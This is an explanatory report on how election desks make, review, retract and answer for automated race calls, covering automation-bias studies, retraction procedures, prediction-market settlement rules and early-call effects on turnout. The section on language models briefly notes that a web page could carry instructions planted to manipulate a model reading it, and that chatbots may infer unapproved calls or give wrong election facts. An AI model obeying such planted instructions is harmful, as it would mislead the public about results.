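If a desk requires approval, software recommends a call, which isn't published until somebody accepts it. If the desk allows a veto period, software shows the call to staff for a few minutes and then publishes it unless somebody objects. If the desk relies on later review, software publishes the call immediately and people check it afterwards. Veto periods and later review both produce automated calls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these roles: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and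 steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

If software produces 2,000 race calls over three hours, a single reviewer would have 5.4 seconds for each, barely enough to read the candidates' names and the margin. Calls also bunch together because many polls close on the hour.

| Calls a person examines | Time for each | Reviewers if calls arrive evenly | Reviewers if half arrive in the busiest 30 minutes |
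|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.4 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 30 seconds | 6 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 2 minutes | 23 | 67 |
| 200 | 2 minutes | 3 | 7 |

A veto period saves staff only if some calls go out unexamined. With a five-minute period, about 55 calls are open at any moment. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can examine ten in that time, so covering them all takes six people, the same number as approval does. When nobody vetoes a call, a reviewer may have agreed with it, or nobody may have looked at it. The software should therefore record whether anyone opened each call, and the desk should treat unopened calls as unchecked by a person.

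Later review is even worse at catching rare errors. If two of the 2,000 calls are wrong and staff check a random 10%, they have only a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. A better method is for the software to retest every published call after each update and alert someone when a call would no longer qualify.

The last row of the table is the realistic option, and it requires choosing which 200 calls to review. One way is to rank calls by the chance of error multiplied by the harm an error would do. A call in a legislative race with a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong and a harm of 1,000 scores 2, while a call in a very lopsided governor's race with a 1 in 100,000 chance and a harm of 100,000 scores 1, so the legislative race comes first. Reviewers should also get a few calls picked at random, because the software's risk estimates are least reliable when it has missed a fault.

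AP's editors already do something similar, giving races with wide margins a quick look and tight races much more scrutiny, according to Buzbee in Nieman Reports. A quick look is useful if the editor would notice something wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and figures in detail.

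Eighty students each flew eight trials lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong and said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

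| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Participants with the aid followed 65% of its wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen, and 23% of participants followed all six. On average they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that unaided participants outperformed the others. That is true of the events the aid missed, but over all 100 events people did better with the aid.

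A reviewer on a decision desk could make the same mistakes by overlooking a missing town that no alert flagged, or by approving a call that is inconsistent with the county figures. Suppose the software proposed 2,000 calls, two of them wrong. If reviewers stopped only 35% of wrong calls, as these students' behaviour would suggest, they would stop 0.7 on average. If they also delayed 1% of the sound calls, or about 20, there would be about 29 needless delays for each wrong call prevented. Review would still be worthwhile if a wrong call were 200 times as harmful as a delay.

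Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to how often students followed wrong directives or missed unannounced events. Telling them that they must verify every directive, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, made no significant difference either. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

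The second person may have failed to help because the co-pilot watched the same display as the pilot and had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Two reviewers with separate evidence might do better. If each independently let through 65% of wrong calls, about 42% would get past both.

In Mosier, Skitka and Heers's tests of professional pilots, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots were also likely to remember seeing cues that had never appeared, so a reviewer's memory of why a call looked sound is poor evidence of what was on the screen.

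### How far the experiments apply to a decision desk

Race callers are specialists doing their own job, but much of the evidence on automation bias comes from people who were not specialists and were not doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. The flight experiments therefore probably exaggerate how readily an experienced race caller would approve a bad call in a Senate race.

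They may not exaggerate it for the 1,500th legislative seat of the night. Six per cent of the aid's directives were wrong, while a good calling program might be wrong once in 1,000 proposals, so a reviewer would have little reason to expect an error. The students could also check a directive by glancing at a gauge, whereas checking a county's total may take a phone call. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that difficulty in verifying a machine's output may contribute to the bias. It describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, so giving reviewers two minutes instead of five seconds allows a proper check but doesn't guarantee one.

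*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

A desk can measure the bias in its own staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants from the US Military Academy and the general public classify ten aircraft before and after seeing advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. The researchers vary whether the advice is right and how much confidence it deserves. A desk could run a similar test in rehearsal, using old races and planted errors, and count how often a reviewer abandons a correct judgement after seeing a wrong recommendation. It would need to repeat the test because people's reliance on a tool changes. *Data Governance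 for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts how judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old decisions.

### Controls a desk would need

For an important race, the reviewer should see the evidence and record a judgement before the software's recommendation appears. The screen should show the share of the outstanding vote that the trailing candidate needs, the share that candidate is forecast to win, and the outstanding vote by place and type, with the source and time of each figure. In Seattle in 2025, a reviewer would ideally have seen Decision Desk HQ's estimate of 71,000 outstanding ballots beside King County's figure of 100,000. For a routine call, one line can be enough if it shows what would have to be wrong for the leader to lose.

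Written reasons for overrides help a desk learn whether its people or its software were right. But a form that the reviewer must complete before stopping a call adds the kind of effort that discouraged corrections in the annotation experiment. The reviewer should be able to stop the call with one keystroke and can give the reason within a few minutes. The software should automatically save the screen and the version of the model and rules it used. It should also keep its original forecast, as UNIVAC's operators should have done in 1952.

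High-stakes races need a second reviewer who works from a different source and decides before learning what the first reviewer thought. ABC had a two-person rule in Florida in 2000 and still followed its competitors. Either reviewer should be able to delay the call without persuading the other.

When a data check fails, the hold should also cover calls already in a veto period. Otherwise the period could end and the software would publish a call while staff are still investigating its data. The software should also stop if the reviewers' screens lose their connection, because reviewers can't object to calls they can't see. Akashic has related safeguards for its published probabilities, including a waiting period after a correction and a freeze on individual contests. Once a hold ends, each call should qualify again on fresh data. At 11 calls a minute, a ten-minute halt creates a queue of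 about 110, and releasing them together would leave no time to see whether the repair had worked.

Anyone on the desk should have authority to stop all automated calls, so that a junior analyst who sees something odd in the feed doesn't have to find a manager first. Restarting them should take two named people. A false alarm does little harm. A ten-minute halt that holds up 110 calls delays each by five minutes on average, or a little over nine hours in total. If a wrong call does 1,000 times as much harm as a three-hour delay, the halt is worthwhile when it has more than about one chance in 320 of preventing a wrong call.

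### The Australian ABC's election computer

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), a public broadcaster unrelated to the American ABC, has long paired an election computer with human analysts. It first used the system at the 1993 federal election, according to BBC's *Veteran ABC election analyst Antony Green hosts final broadcast*. Antony Green, its election analyst, helped design the system and also had editorial responsibility for the election-night results service, according to the ABC's profile, *Antony Green*. In AAP's *I won't miss the pressure*, he describes himself as "still intimately involved" in how the graphics and online system work. Because he knew how the program produced the results he was responsible for, he was well placed to recognise when it had labelled a seat wrongly. It is unclear how often he overrode a label.

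Analysts covering Australian elections have good reasons to overrule the software. Voters rank the candidates, so the winner depends on later preferences as well as first choices. On election night, officials sort the ballots between the two candidates they expect to finish on top, as the AEC's *Federal election counting 101* (2025) explains. If they choose the wrong pair, they have to restart that count, and a program using the old count would be analysing the wrong contest. In 2025 the second and third candidates were less than five points apart in 30 seats, according to The Tally Room's *Australia 2025* (2025).

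People can misjudge such seats too, as they did in Bradfield, in Sydney. On 12 May 2025, nine days after the election, Ben Raue reported in The Tally Room's *Close seats liveblog* that the seat had been called for the Liberal, Gisele Kapterian, who led by 205 votes. Raue thought too few ballots remained for the independent, Nicolette Boele, to catch up. The next day the lead was 59, and he wrote that the seat might be in play. A recount put Boele ahead by 26 votes. With more than 100,000 voters, a lead of 205 is about 0.2 points, so a fixed half-point rule would have stopped software from making that call.

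The broadcaster was luckier in the Melbourne seat of Goldstein. It called the seat for Tim Wilson when he led by 684 votes and postal ballots were running strongly in his favour, according to The New Daily's *Silver lining for depleted Liberals in teal contests* (2025). The call was right, but SBS's *Liberal candidate Tim Wilson wins Goldstein by 175 votes* reported that final margin after a partial recount, nearly three-quarters less than his lead at the time of the call.

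Raue did better when he knew why his model was weak. In Bean, the model forecast that Labor's David Smith would regain the lead, but Raue warned that the forecast "isn't based on much", because the independent had no earlier result there to compare with. In Longman, the model had Labor ahead for a week, by between half a vote and 339 votes. Raue withheld a call because he doubted the model's assumptions about ballots from outside the area. A late batch then put the Liberal National candidate 335 votes ahead with 765 left to count. Labor needed 72% of those, and Raue called the seat for the Liberal National candidate, against his model's long-standing forecast.

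The Poll Bludger, another Australian site, publishes more about how its software labels seats. Its results system (2025) uses a lighter shade for a candidate who is ahead and a darker one for a winner, alongside probability estimates. The usual cut-off for calling a seat is 99%, but *The second morning after (open thread)* (2025) used 95% for a written summary of seats that had changed hands. The site says its system was very cautious in 2022 about seats with strong independents or Greens. That caution is sensible, because even a well-calibrated program would get one or two seats wrong if it called 150 of them at exactly 99%.

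### Language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help an election desk with its reading. In competitive races, AP's analysts may have to confirm how many ballots are left to count, according to WHYY's *AP has declared winners in elections for nearly 180 years*. Counties often give that information in notices with no common format. A language model could extract the number, the type of ballot and the time of the statement, and attach the sentence it relied on. A person should confirm any figure that would change whether a race is ready to call.

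Newsrooms have said little publicly about such uses. Under its agreement with AP, OpenAI is a customer for results and doesn't take part in calling races. The agreement doesn't show whether language models help in the background.

A model could also draft the explanation that accompanies a call, but the reviewer should decide on the call before reading it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those it suggested. A fluent explanation of why a race is over could similarly sway a reviewer who is supposed to be looking for reasons to wait.

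The call itself should rest on a tested rule that always gives the same answer for the same data. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may change it between elections. Old elections are also a poor test of a model, because its training text probably includes the results. A desk could hide the names and places, but the vote totals alone might identify a famous race. If the model reads web pages, a hostile page could include instructions meant to manipulate it.

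There is a good case for giving these models more to do. A person with 2,000 calls to approve has only seconds for each, while many copies of a model could investigate them all at once. They could compare a county's total with figures from its towns, read local reports and check whether a candidate withdrew late. In 2011, such a search might have found the Brookfield votes missing from Waukesha County's total. Reproducibility is a concern, but a desk could reduce it by keeping one version of a model, saving everything it read and testing it through several elections without using its output.

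A sensible first step would be to let a language model stop a routine call but not make one. Suppose it caught half of the wrong calls and wrongly stopped 2% of the sound ones. With two wrong calls in 2,000, it would prevent one on average and send about 40 sound calls to people for review. At two minutes each, those reviews would take 80 minutes. Letting the model make calls would require much stronger evidence. It would need to have called thousands of contested races without a mistake, each before it could have learned the result.

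## Publishing, correcting and answering for a call

Most of the audience for a race call receives it through other organisations' software, so a desk that withdraws a call has to get the retraction to every website, broadcaster and program that received the call, including some it has never dealt with.

### How a call spreads

According to the Associated Press developers' guide from 2016, customers' programs request updates from AP's server at regular intervals and receive a list of the races whose votes, call or candidate details have changed since the last request. A customer's software can then change a broadcast graphic or send a phone alert automatically, just as NPR's software adds its check marks. AP also supplies reports on the balance of power in Congress, so one call can change a seat total on another page.

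A news ticker can miss a retraction. AP offers customers a filter that returns only races with a declared winner, and suggests using it to update tickers. When AP withdraws a call, the race drops out of the filtered results. A ticker program that looks only for new winners could keep showing the withdrawn call all night, so it also has to check for races that have disappeared from the results.

Customers also receive updates at different speeds. Poynter (2015) reported that AP's older file-transfer service typically ran more than a minute behind its newer one, and that AP expected many news organisations to keep the old service as a backup. One site could therefore add a call after another had removed it. Phone alerts are harder to correct because the outlet has to send a second alert to everyone who received the first.

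A desk should send each retraction as a separate message, with the ID number of the call it cancels, through every channel that carried the call. Each customer's software should confirm receipt, and staff should phone any customer whose software doesn't. Rehearsals with test data should include retractions, so that customers learn before election night whether their programs can handle them.

### Blockchains, prediction markets and chatbots

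AP has also supplied race calls to blockchains, which are shared records kept on many computers and hard to alter. It does this through Chainlink, a network that connects blockchains to outside data, and programs can use a call to trigger a payment automatically, according to America's Newspapers. AP signs the data cryptographically, which proves that a call came from AP but not that it is right. Dwayne Desaulniers, AP's director of blockchain and data licensing, told Easton in *Putting the facts on blockchain* that AP's 2020 calls helped settle prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. AP could add a retraction to the record, but a program that had already paid the wrong people might have no way to recover the money.

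Some prediction markets use media calls in their settlement rules. UMA's *U.S. Presidential Election* (2024) explained that Polymarket's 2024 presidential market would settle once AP, Fox News and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. If they never agreed, it would pay according to who took office on 20 January. All three called the race for Donald Trump, and Fortune (2024) reported that the market, by then worth $3.6 billion, settled at about 11 a.m. the day after the election. That was about five and a half hours after AP's call.

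Kalshi, a rival market, adopted a slower rule in October 2025. Its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) allows it to settle an American election contract early if at least four of eight named organisations have declared the same winner, none has contradicted them, and 48 hours have passed without a retraction by any of the four. The eight are AP, Decision Desk HQ, the New York Times, CNN, Fox, NBC, CBS and ABC. The rule amended existing contracts, and Kalshi may have used other terms for the 2026 midterms.

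Four declarations provide less protection than they seem to, because a plain statement in a news article counts as a declaration, and a local station's statement can count as its network's. One AP call could count four times if the New York Times and two networks' local stations repeated it in articles. Kalshi could prevent this by counting only calls from separate decision desks, but nearly all the desks on the list would still be using AP's vote count.

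These rules matter more as trading grows. *Midterm trading reached $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket, Pew finds* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures that put the face value of midterm contracts traded on the two sites by 4 November 2026 at about $2.7 billion. AP now supplies vote counts and race calls directly to Kalshi. CNN, whose calls can help settle Kalshi's contracts, agreed to show Kalshi's forecasts on air, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). CNN's decision desk would do well to keep those forecasts off its own screens.

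ChatGPT began showing AP's live vote counts for elections in the United States and Brazil in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The announcement doesn't cover race calls. If someone asks who won and a chatbot infers the answer from a large lead, it has in effect made a race call that no desk approved. A safer design would repeat a named desk's call with the time it was made, and otherwise answer that nobody has called the race.

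A Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study came out in May and didn't test live results, so the error rate on election night could be quite different. If a call is retracted after a conversation has ended, the user also won't get a correction from the chatbot unless its operator contacts them.

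### What each call should leave behind

A desk can explain or withdraw a call properly only if it knows what the call was based on. It should save a record before publication and never overwrite it. For the imagined governor's race, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Time of call | 12:04 a.m. |
| Votes counted | Democrat 450,000, Republican 400,000, from the 12:01 a.m. update |
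| Outstanding vote | 150,000, with the source and time of each county's figure |
| Republican's needed and forecast shares | 66.7% and 54% |
| Software | Version numbers of the model and the calling rules |
| Rule met | Chance of error below one in 1,000, with no data holds |
| Approval | The editor's name, or "none" for an automated call |
| Explanation | The Republican needs two-thirds of the remaining ballots, and past results point to just over half |

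A record of the evidence behind a call would let a publisher judge its analysts on that evidence instead of on viewers' anger, which Fox News faced after calling Arizona in 2020. In Seattle in 2025, such a record could have settled whether the county had supplied Decision Desk HQ's figure of 71,000 outstanding ballots.

The Associated Press (AP) used to explain very little in public. In 2014, its alerts were usually at most 120 characters long, according to Nieman Lab's *When the winner's name isn't enough* (2024). In 2022, it published stories explaining how it determined which party had won the House and the Senate. Its executive editor, Julie Pace, called that year's openness about race calls unprecedented, AP reported.

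For 2024, AP added a livestream of results and state-by-state guides called Decision Notes. It also planned to tell readers when officials were taking a break from counting. Robert Yoon, who led work on the guides, said that silence gives "bad actors" an opening, Nieman Lab reported. If a candidate claims victory or concedes before AP has called the race, AP has promised that its stories will explain why it is waiting, according to WBUR.

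These explanations help readers follow the prominent races. Someone investigating a disputed call would also need the exact data, the software version and the name of whoever approved the call. No major desk is known to publish these for every race. Among other organisations, NBC and ABC give their confidence thresholds, the Washington Post has released model code, and Decision Desk HQ lists retractions, including a competitor's.

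Writing a separate story about each call would take too long. At 20 minutes each, 4,500 contested races would need 1,500 hours. Software could instead fill in a one-sentence explanation from the record, and reporters could write about the races people are arguing over.

### California's 21st district, 2018

AP called California's 21st District for David Valadao, the Republican incumbent, at 10:59 p.m. on election night, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). He led T.J. Cox by about 4,400 votes. Decision Desk HQ made the same call and put the lead at eight points. It retracted the call in *Race Call Retraction in CA-21* (Finnigan, 2018).

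AP's David Scott told the Los Angeles Times that California had usually counted about 25% of its vote after election day, and closer to 30% in 2016. In 2018 the state counted 41% after election day, and this district counted 40.5%. Scott also said the late votes were very different from those counted earlier.

Those figures show how much the first of these surprises mattered. If the leader is ahead by a fraction m of the votes counted, and a fraction f of all ballots is outstanding, then

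needed share = 1/2 + m(1 − f) / (2f)

| Ballots still outstanding | Share Cox needed with an eight-point deficit |
|---|---|
| 25%, the usual figure | 62.0% |
| 30%, about the 2016 figure | 59.3% |
| 40.5%, this district in 2018 | 55.9% |

Cox won about 57% of the late ballots. Valadao's eight-point lead of 4,400 votes implies that officials had counted about 55,000 ballots by the end of the night and had about 37,000 left. Cox ended up winning by 862 votes, so he must have beaten Valadao by about 14 points among the late ballots. If only 30% of the ballots had been outstanding and Cox had won the same share of them, Valadao would have stayed ahead by more than a point. AP hasn't published the estimate it used that night, but Scott's account suggests that it expected far fewer late ballots.

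AP's retraction also came late. On 21 November, an update from Fresno County cut Valadao's lead to just over 400 votes, with thousands left to count in areas that favoured Cox. Decision Desk HQ withdrew its call that day, and Finnigan promised to repost the notice after Thanksgiving in case people missed it. AP waited until 26 November, when Cox took the lead. Roll Call's *Democrats Poised to Flip Another California Seat as AP Retracts Call* (2018) put that lead at 436 votes, and AP's story, carried by CapRadio (2018), put it at 438.

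Nate Silver, then editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, wrote that AP should have retracted its call two weeks earlier, according to the Washington Examiner. FiveThirtyEight already rated the race as leaning towards Cox. The criticism is fair by AP's own standard, because the call was no longer justified once Cox had a path to victory again. If 5,000 ballots remained on 21 November (a guess for illustration), Cox needed 54% of them, a smaller share than he had been winning.

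Some later accounts of the case are misleading. California Globe's *California's 21st CD is Last to be Called Nationwide* attributes the retractions to news that Tulare County hadn't finished counting. But the AP notice it reproduces gives Cox's new lead as the reason, and says AP would make no new call until certification. KQED's *A Close Race for Central Valley Congressional Seat — Again* says "some newspapers" had called the race too soon, but those newspapers relied on AP's call.

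Kalshi's 48-hour wait would not have prevented a wrong payout in the Valadao race. According to Finnigan, AP and the networks all called the race on election night. If the rule had existed then, the market could have paid out on Valadao by 9 November, 12 days before the first of these retractions. The wait would have been long enough in Seattle, where Decision Desk HQ's call lasted only a day.

### When and how to retract

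Waiting for the lead to change hands is too late. Suppose that leaving up a call that proves wrong does harm H, withdrawing one that proves right does harm N, and p is the current chance that the named candidate will lose. Retraction is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)N, or p > N / (N + H)

If leaving up a wrong call is nine times as harmful as withdrawing a sound one, the desk should retract a call when p, the probability that it is wrong, passes 10%. Small changes in the count would rarely trigger a retraction. If the probabilities are well calibrated and the desk makes a call when p is 0.1%, the chance that p ever reaches 10% is at most 1%.

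Other events should prompt a review regardless of the model's estimate. AP called North Carolina's 9th district for Mark Harris in 2018 after his opponent conceded, then withdrew the call when the state elections board delayed certification over claims of absentee-ballot fraud, as Political Wire (2018) reported. The board could order a new election even if the fraud was too small to change the winner, so a program that checked only the vote totals would not have flagged the call.

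A workable procedure has six steps:

1. After every update, the software retests each published call and alerts an editor if p has passed the retraction limit. Staff also start a review if a source corrects its figures, the lead changes or officials delay certification.
2. During the review, the software stops sending alerts about the race and holds any call that depends on it, such as control of a chamber.
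3. An editor who did not approve the original call decides within ten minutes. If nobody decides in time, the software withdraws the call if it was automated. A call that a person approved stays up until a person withdraws it.
4. The desk sends the retraction to every recipient and posts it wherever the call appeared.
5. The public notice names the candidate, gives the times of the call and the retraction, explains what changed and says what the desk will wait for before calling the race again.
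6. The desk adds the retraction to the original record and later publishes what it learned.

The ten minutes give the editor time to check for typing errors, since an extra digit in the trailing candidate's total could make a sound call look wrong. The editor who decides should not be the person who made the call, because that person has a reason to defend it.

Retracting a call requires a public notice as well as a change to the race's status. If a desk only removes the check mark and puts the race back under "too early to call", the page becomes correct, but people who saw the call earlier still believe it. A notice is necessary even if the check mark came from a display fault and the desk never called the race.

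Retractions are more common than the famous cases suggest. Scott estimated that AP had withdrawn about two dozen of its 7,000 calls in the 2018 season, or about one in 290, mostly because counties had made tabulation errors. A desk that automated thousands of calls should expect to use its retraction procedure every year.

### Who answers for a wrong call

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
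|---|---|---|
| Election office | The official count and statements about remaining ballots | Wrong figures and slow corrections |
| Data supplier | Collecting, checking and sending the count | Entry errors and lost retractions |
| Software maker | The model and its tests | Defects and overstated accuracy |
| Decision desk | The threshold, the eligible races and the choice to publish | The call |
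| Outlet that repeats the call | Attribution and the speed of its corrections | Hiding the source, or leaving up a withdrawn call |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. AP supplies data and makes calls, while Decision Desk HQ does both and builds its own model. An outlet that relies on someone else's calls should say so, as News From The States did in *Democrats win sizable US House majority amid sweep of close races* (2026). Readers then know who made the call and where to look for a correction.

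A publisher is responsible for a wrong call even if software caused it. Its managers chose the program, set the threshold, decided which races it could call and published the result under the organisation's name. The publisher is also responsible when the county's data are wrong. AP attributes most of its errors to officials' mistakes, but it withdraws those calls as its own. A useful explanation of a wrong call would name the decision that failed, such as the desk letting software use an estimate of outstanding ballots without comparing it with the county's figure.

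### What the law requires

US law leaves race calls almost entirely to the organisations that make them. The Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign money, has no authority over vote counts or results. No federal law requires a licence to call races, sets a confidence threshold or makes a desk reveal its methods, and such rules would be hard to defend under the First Amendment's protection of the press. Desks wait for polls to close under their own policies.

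General law on publishing still applies. Naming the wrong winner rarely defames anybody, because losing an election isn't disgraceful. An automatically written explanation is riskier, for example if it includes a false claim that a county clerk committed fraud. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, public officials who sue over statements about their official conduct must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If nobody read the claim before software published it, it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine. A court might find it reckless to keep using a program that had produced similar false claims before.

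A trader who lost money because of a wrong call would probably struggle to recover it from a news organisation. In *Jaillet v. Cashman*, New York courts in the 1920s rejected a claim by an investor who had sold shares after Dow Jones's news ticker misreported a Supreme Court ruling. Customers who buy race calls directly may have stronger claims, depending on their contracts. A market operator can also choose to cover some losses. When Kalshi changed its rules in 2025, it said it expected to reimburse traders who had bought contracts on that year's elections before the change and lost a payout because of it.

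The election category of high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act probably doesn't cover race calls. It includes systems whose intended purpose is to sway the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote (European Union, 2024). According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, such systems can enter the EU market only after a risk assessment. Race-calling software is meant to report a result after people have voted. The category excludes tools whose output people don't directly see, such as those for campaign logistics. A published call wouldn't qualify for that exclusion, but it doesn't need to if its purpose already puts it outside the category.

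A call that appears while people elsewhere are still voting is a harder case, because it could affect turnout. Classification under the AI Act depends on a system's intended use, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), so an unintended effect on turnout would probably not bring a system into this category, but a program built to discourage voters with early calls would fall within it. Adding a human reviewer would make no difference, since the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. The drafts date from May 2026 (Data Protection Report, 2026) and assume that the duties for this category begin on 2 December 2027 (Modulos).

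Article 50 of the Act may matter more to a desk that publishes in Europe. It requires publishers to disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If a language model wrote the explanations for race calls and software published them without human review, the desk would probably have to label them as AI-generated.

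## How the timing, errors and authorship of calls affect public trust

A decision desk chooses when to call a race and how much to disclose about who or what made the call. These choices can affect people who haven't voted yet and people who already doubt the count.

### Early calls and turnout in 1980

At about 8:15 p.m. Eastern time on 4 November 1980, NBC projected that Ronald Reagan had beaten President Jimmy Carter. Polls on the West Coast stayed open for nearly three more hours, and Carter conceded before they closed. Some losing candidates for Congress blamed the call for their defeats.

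Delli Carpini (1984), in *Scooping the Voters?*, compared 190 congressional districts where people could still vote after the call with 245 where the polls had closed. He calculated each district's normal vote by averaging its votes in the four presidential elections from 1968 to 1980, then measured how far the 1980 vote departed from that average.

| Change from the normal vote, in percentage points | Polls already closed | Polls still open | Difference |
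|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout for president | −2.1 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Turnout for Congress | −3.4 | −4.4 | −1.0 |
| Carter's vote | −0.7 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Democratic vote for Congress | −0.8 | −3.7 | −2.9 |
| Republican vote for Congress | −0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 |

The effect on turnout is small. The 4.7-point swing to Republican candidates for Congress is much larger, and 14 races had margins smaller than that swing. An estimate that allowed for differences between districts reduced the number to five.

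The swing is harder to attribute to the call than the fall in turnout. A one-point fall in turnout could produce at most a one-point swing, even if every missing voter was a Democrat. The rest must have come from people changing their vote after hearing the news, or from a trend unrelated to it. Delli Carpini found similar patterns outside the West Coast, which counts against a purely regional explanation. But the Republican vote for Congress did not rise with the number of hours the polls stayed open, and may have fallen, which would be unlikely if voters were rushing to join the winning side. Delli Carpini also could not separate the effect of NBC's call from that of Carter's concession.

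Other studies of the same night, reviewed by Delli Carpini, had findings ranging from no effect on turnout to a possible fall of 6 to 12 percent. The high figure came from a survey by John Jackson of the University of Michigan. In *Media Predictions and Voter Turnout in the United States, Election Day 1980*, Jackson (1992) describes asking people what time they voted and whether and when they had heard early results. This design links the news to individual voters, which district totals can't do, but it depends on people remembering the order of events and admitting that they didn't vote.

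In a 1986 review of the evidence, Seymour Sudman concluded that an early call might reduce the vote by 1 to 5 percent in districts whose polls close well after 8 p.m. Eastern (Hendler, 2008, *Does Calling Count?*). He limited this estimate to elections that had looked close until exit polls pointed to a clear winner. A call that confirms an expected landslide gives voters much less new information.

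### Stronger evidence from France and Brazil

A 2005 reform in France provides a cleaner test. Voters in some of the country's overseas territories used to vote after the mainland result was public. Since the reform, those in the western territories have voted a day before the mainland. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares turnout before and after the change with turnout in places the reform didn't affect. It estimates that knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner.

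That estimate is probably too high for the United States. The French forecasts were almost exact, and the presidential race is the only one on a French presidential ballot, while Americans who already know who will be president can still vote for a governor or a school board. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates a smaller drop in turnout, of 3 to 4 points, in mainland France in 2017, when Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls before voting ended.

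In Brazil in 2018, faulty fingerprint checks left some people still queuing to vote when officials began releasing results. In the presidential runoff, voting machines that stayed open late recorded about 12 points more support for the leading candidate than otherwise expected, mostly because voters switched sides. Early results can therefore change votes as well as turnout, although a large partial count tells voters more about who is winning than a projection in one American state does.

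### Florida's western counties in 2000

In 2000, NBC called Florida for Al Gore 11 minutes before polls closed in the state's heavily Republican western panhandle. Lott (2005), in *The impact of early media election calls on Republican voting rates*, used presidential voting data from 1976 to 2000 and found an unusually large drop in Republican voting there in 2000, while voting by other people changed little. The networks had also wrongly reported that polls in the area were closed, but Lott argued that the call for Gore better explained the drop, because the false reports would have discouraged all voters.

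The political scientist Henry Brady disputed this. He reasoned that the call could have cost George W. Bush many votes only if people who had not yet voted heard it in time and then decided not to vote because of it. *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology* (Brady, Collier and Seawright, 2006) summarises his conclusion that these conditions were not met.

The timing matters because few people had yet to vote, as a rough calculation shows. If 300,000 people in the area voted in person, spread evenly over 12 hours, and two-thirds of them supported Bush, about 4,600 would have been due to vote in the last 11 minutes, including about 3,100 Bush supporters. If a fifth of those supporters heard the call and a tenth of those who heard it gave up on voting, Bush would have lost about 60 votes. He would have lost 1,000 only if a third of his remaining supporters had stayed away.

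Apart from the 11 minutes, these figures are guesses, and after-work crowds could make the last minutes busier than average. But no plausible crowd would be big enough to cause a large loss in so short a time. Lott's data may show a real drop in Republican voting without showing that the call caused it. Brady's argument is more convincing because it tests the proposed cause directly.

### Waiting for polls to close

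The practical remedy is to wait before making a call. In 1984, after the outcry over Reagan's victory and hearings in Congress, NBC decided not to call a new president until all the polls in a state had closed, according to Pacific Standard's *No, the Media Didn’t Screw Over Bernie Sanders in California*. NBC's Florida call in 2000 broke that standard, so either the network had loosened the policy or its desk did not apply it to a state with two closing times.

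Morton and colleagues cite a survey of 66 countries, of which 59 allowed exit polls on election day. 41 of those 59 had laws against publishing the results until all voting had ended.

Holding back calls state by state still lets western voters learn who will be president before they vote, because a candidate can win enough eastern and central states to secure the presidency while Californians are still voting. In 1996, western election officials complained to the networks that early calls put some 50 million Americans at risk of casting votes that counted for less. CBS replied that it had promised only to hold back calls for individual states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Record Low State Voter Turnout Is Predicted*.

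A desk could stop its software from announcing a president until polls close on the West Coast. This would help only a little, because anyone can add up the electoral votes from the state calls. Holding back every state until the last polls close would solve the problem, but eastern viewers would wait for hours, and candidates could claim victory in the meantime.

### How delay affects trust

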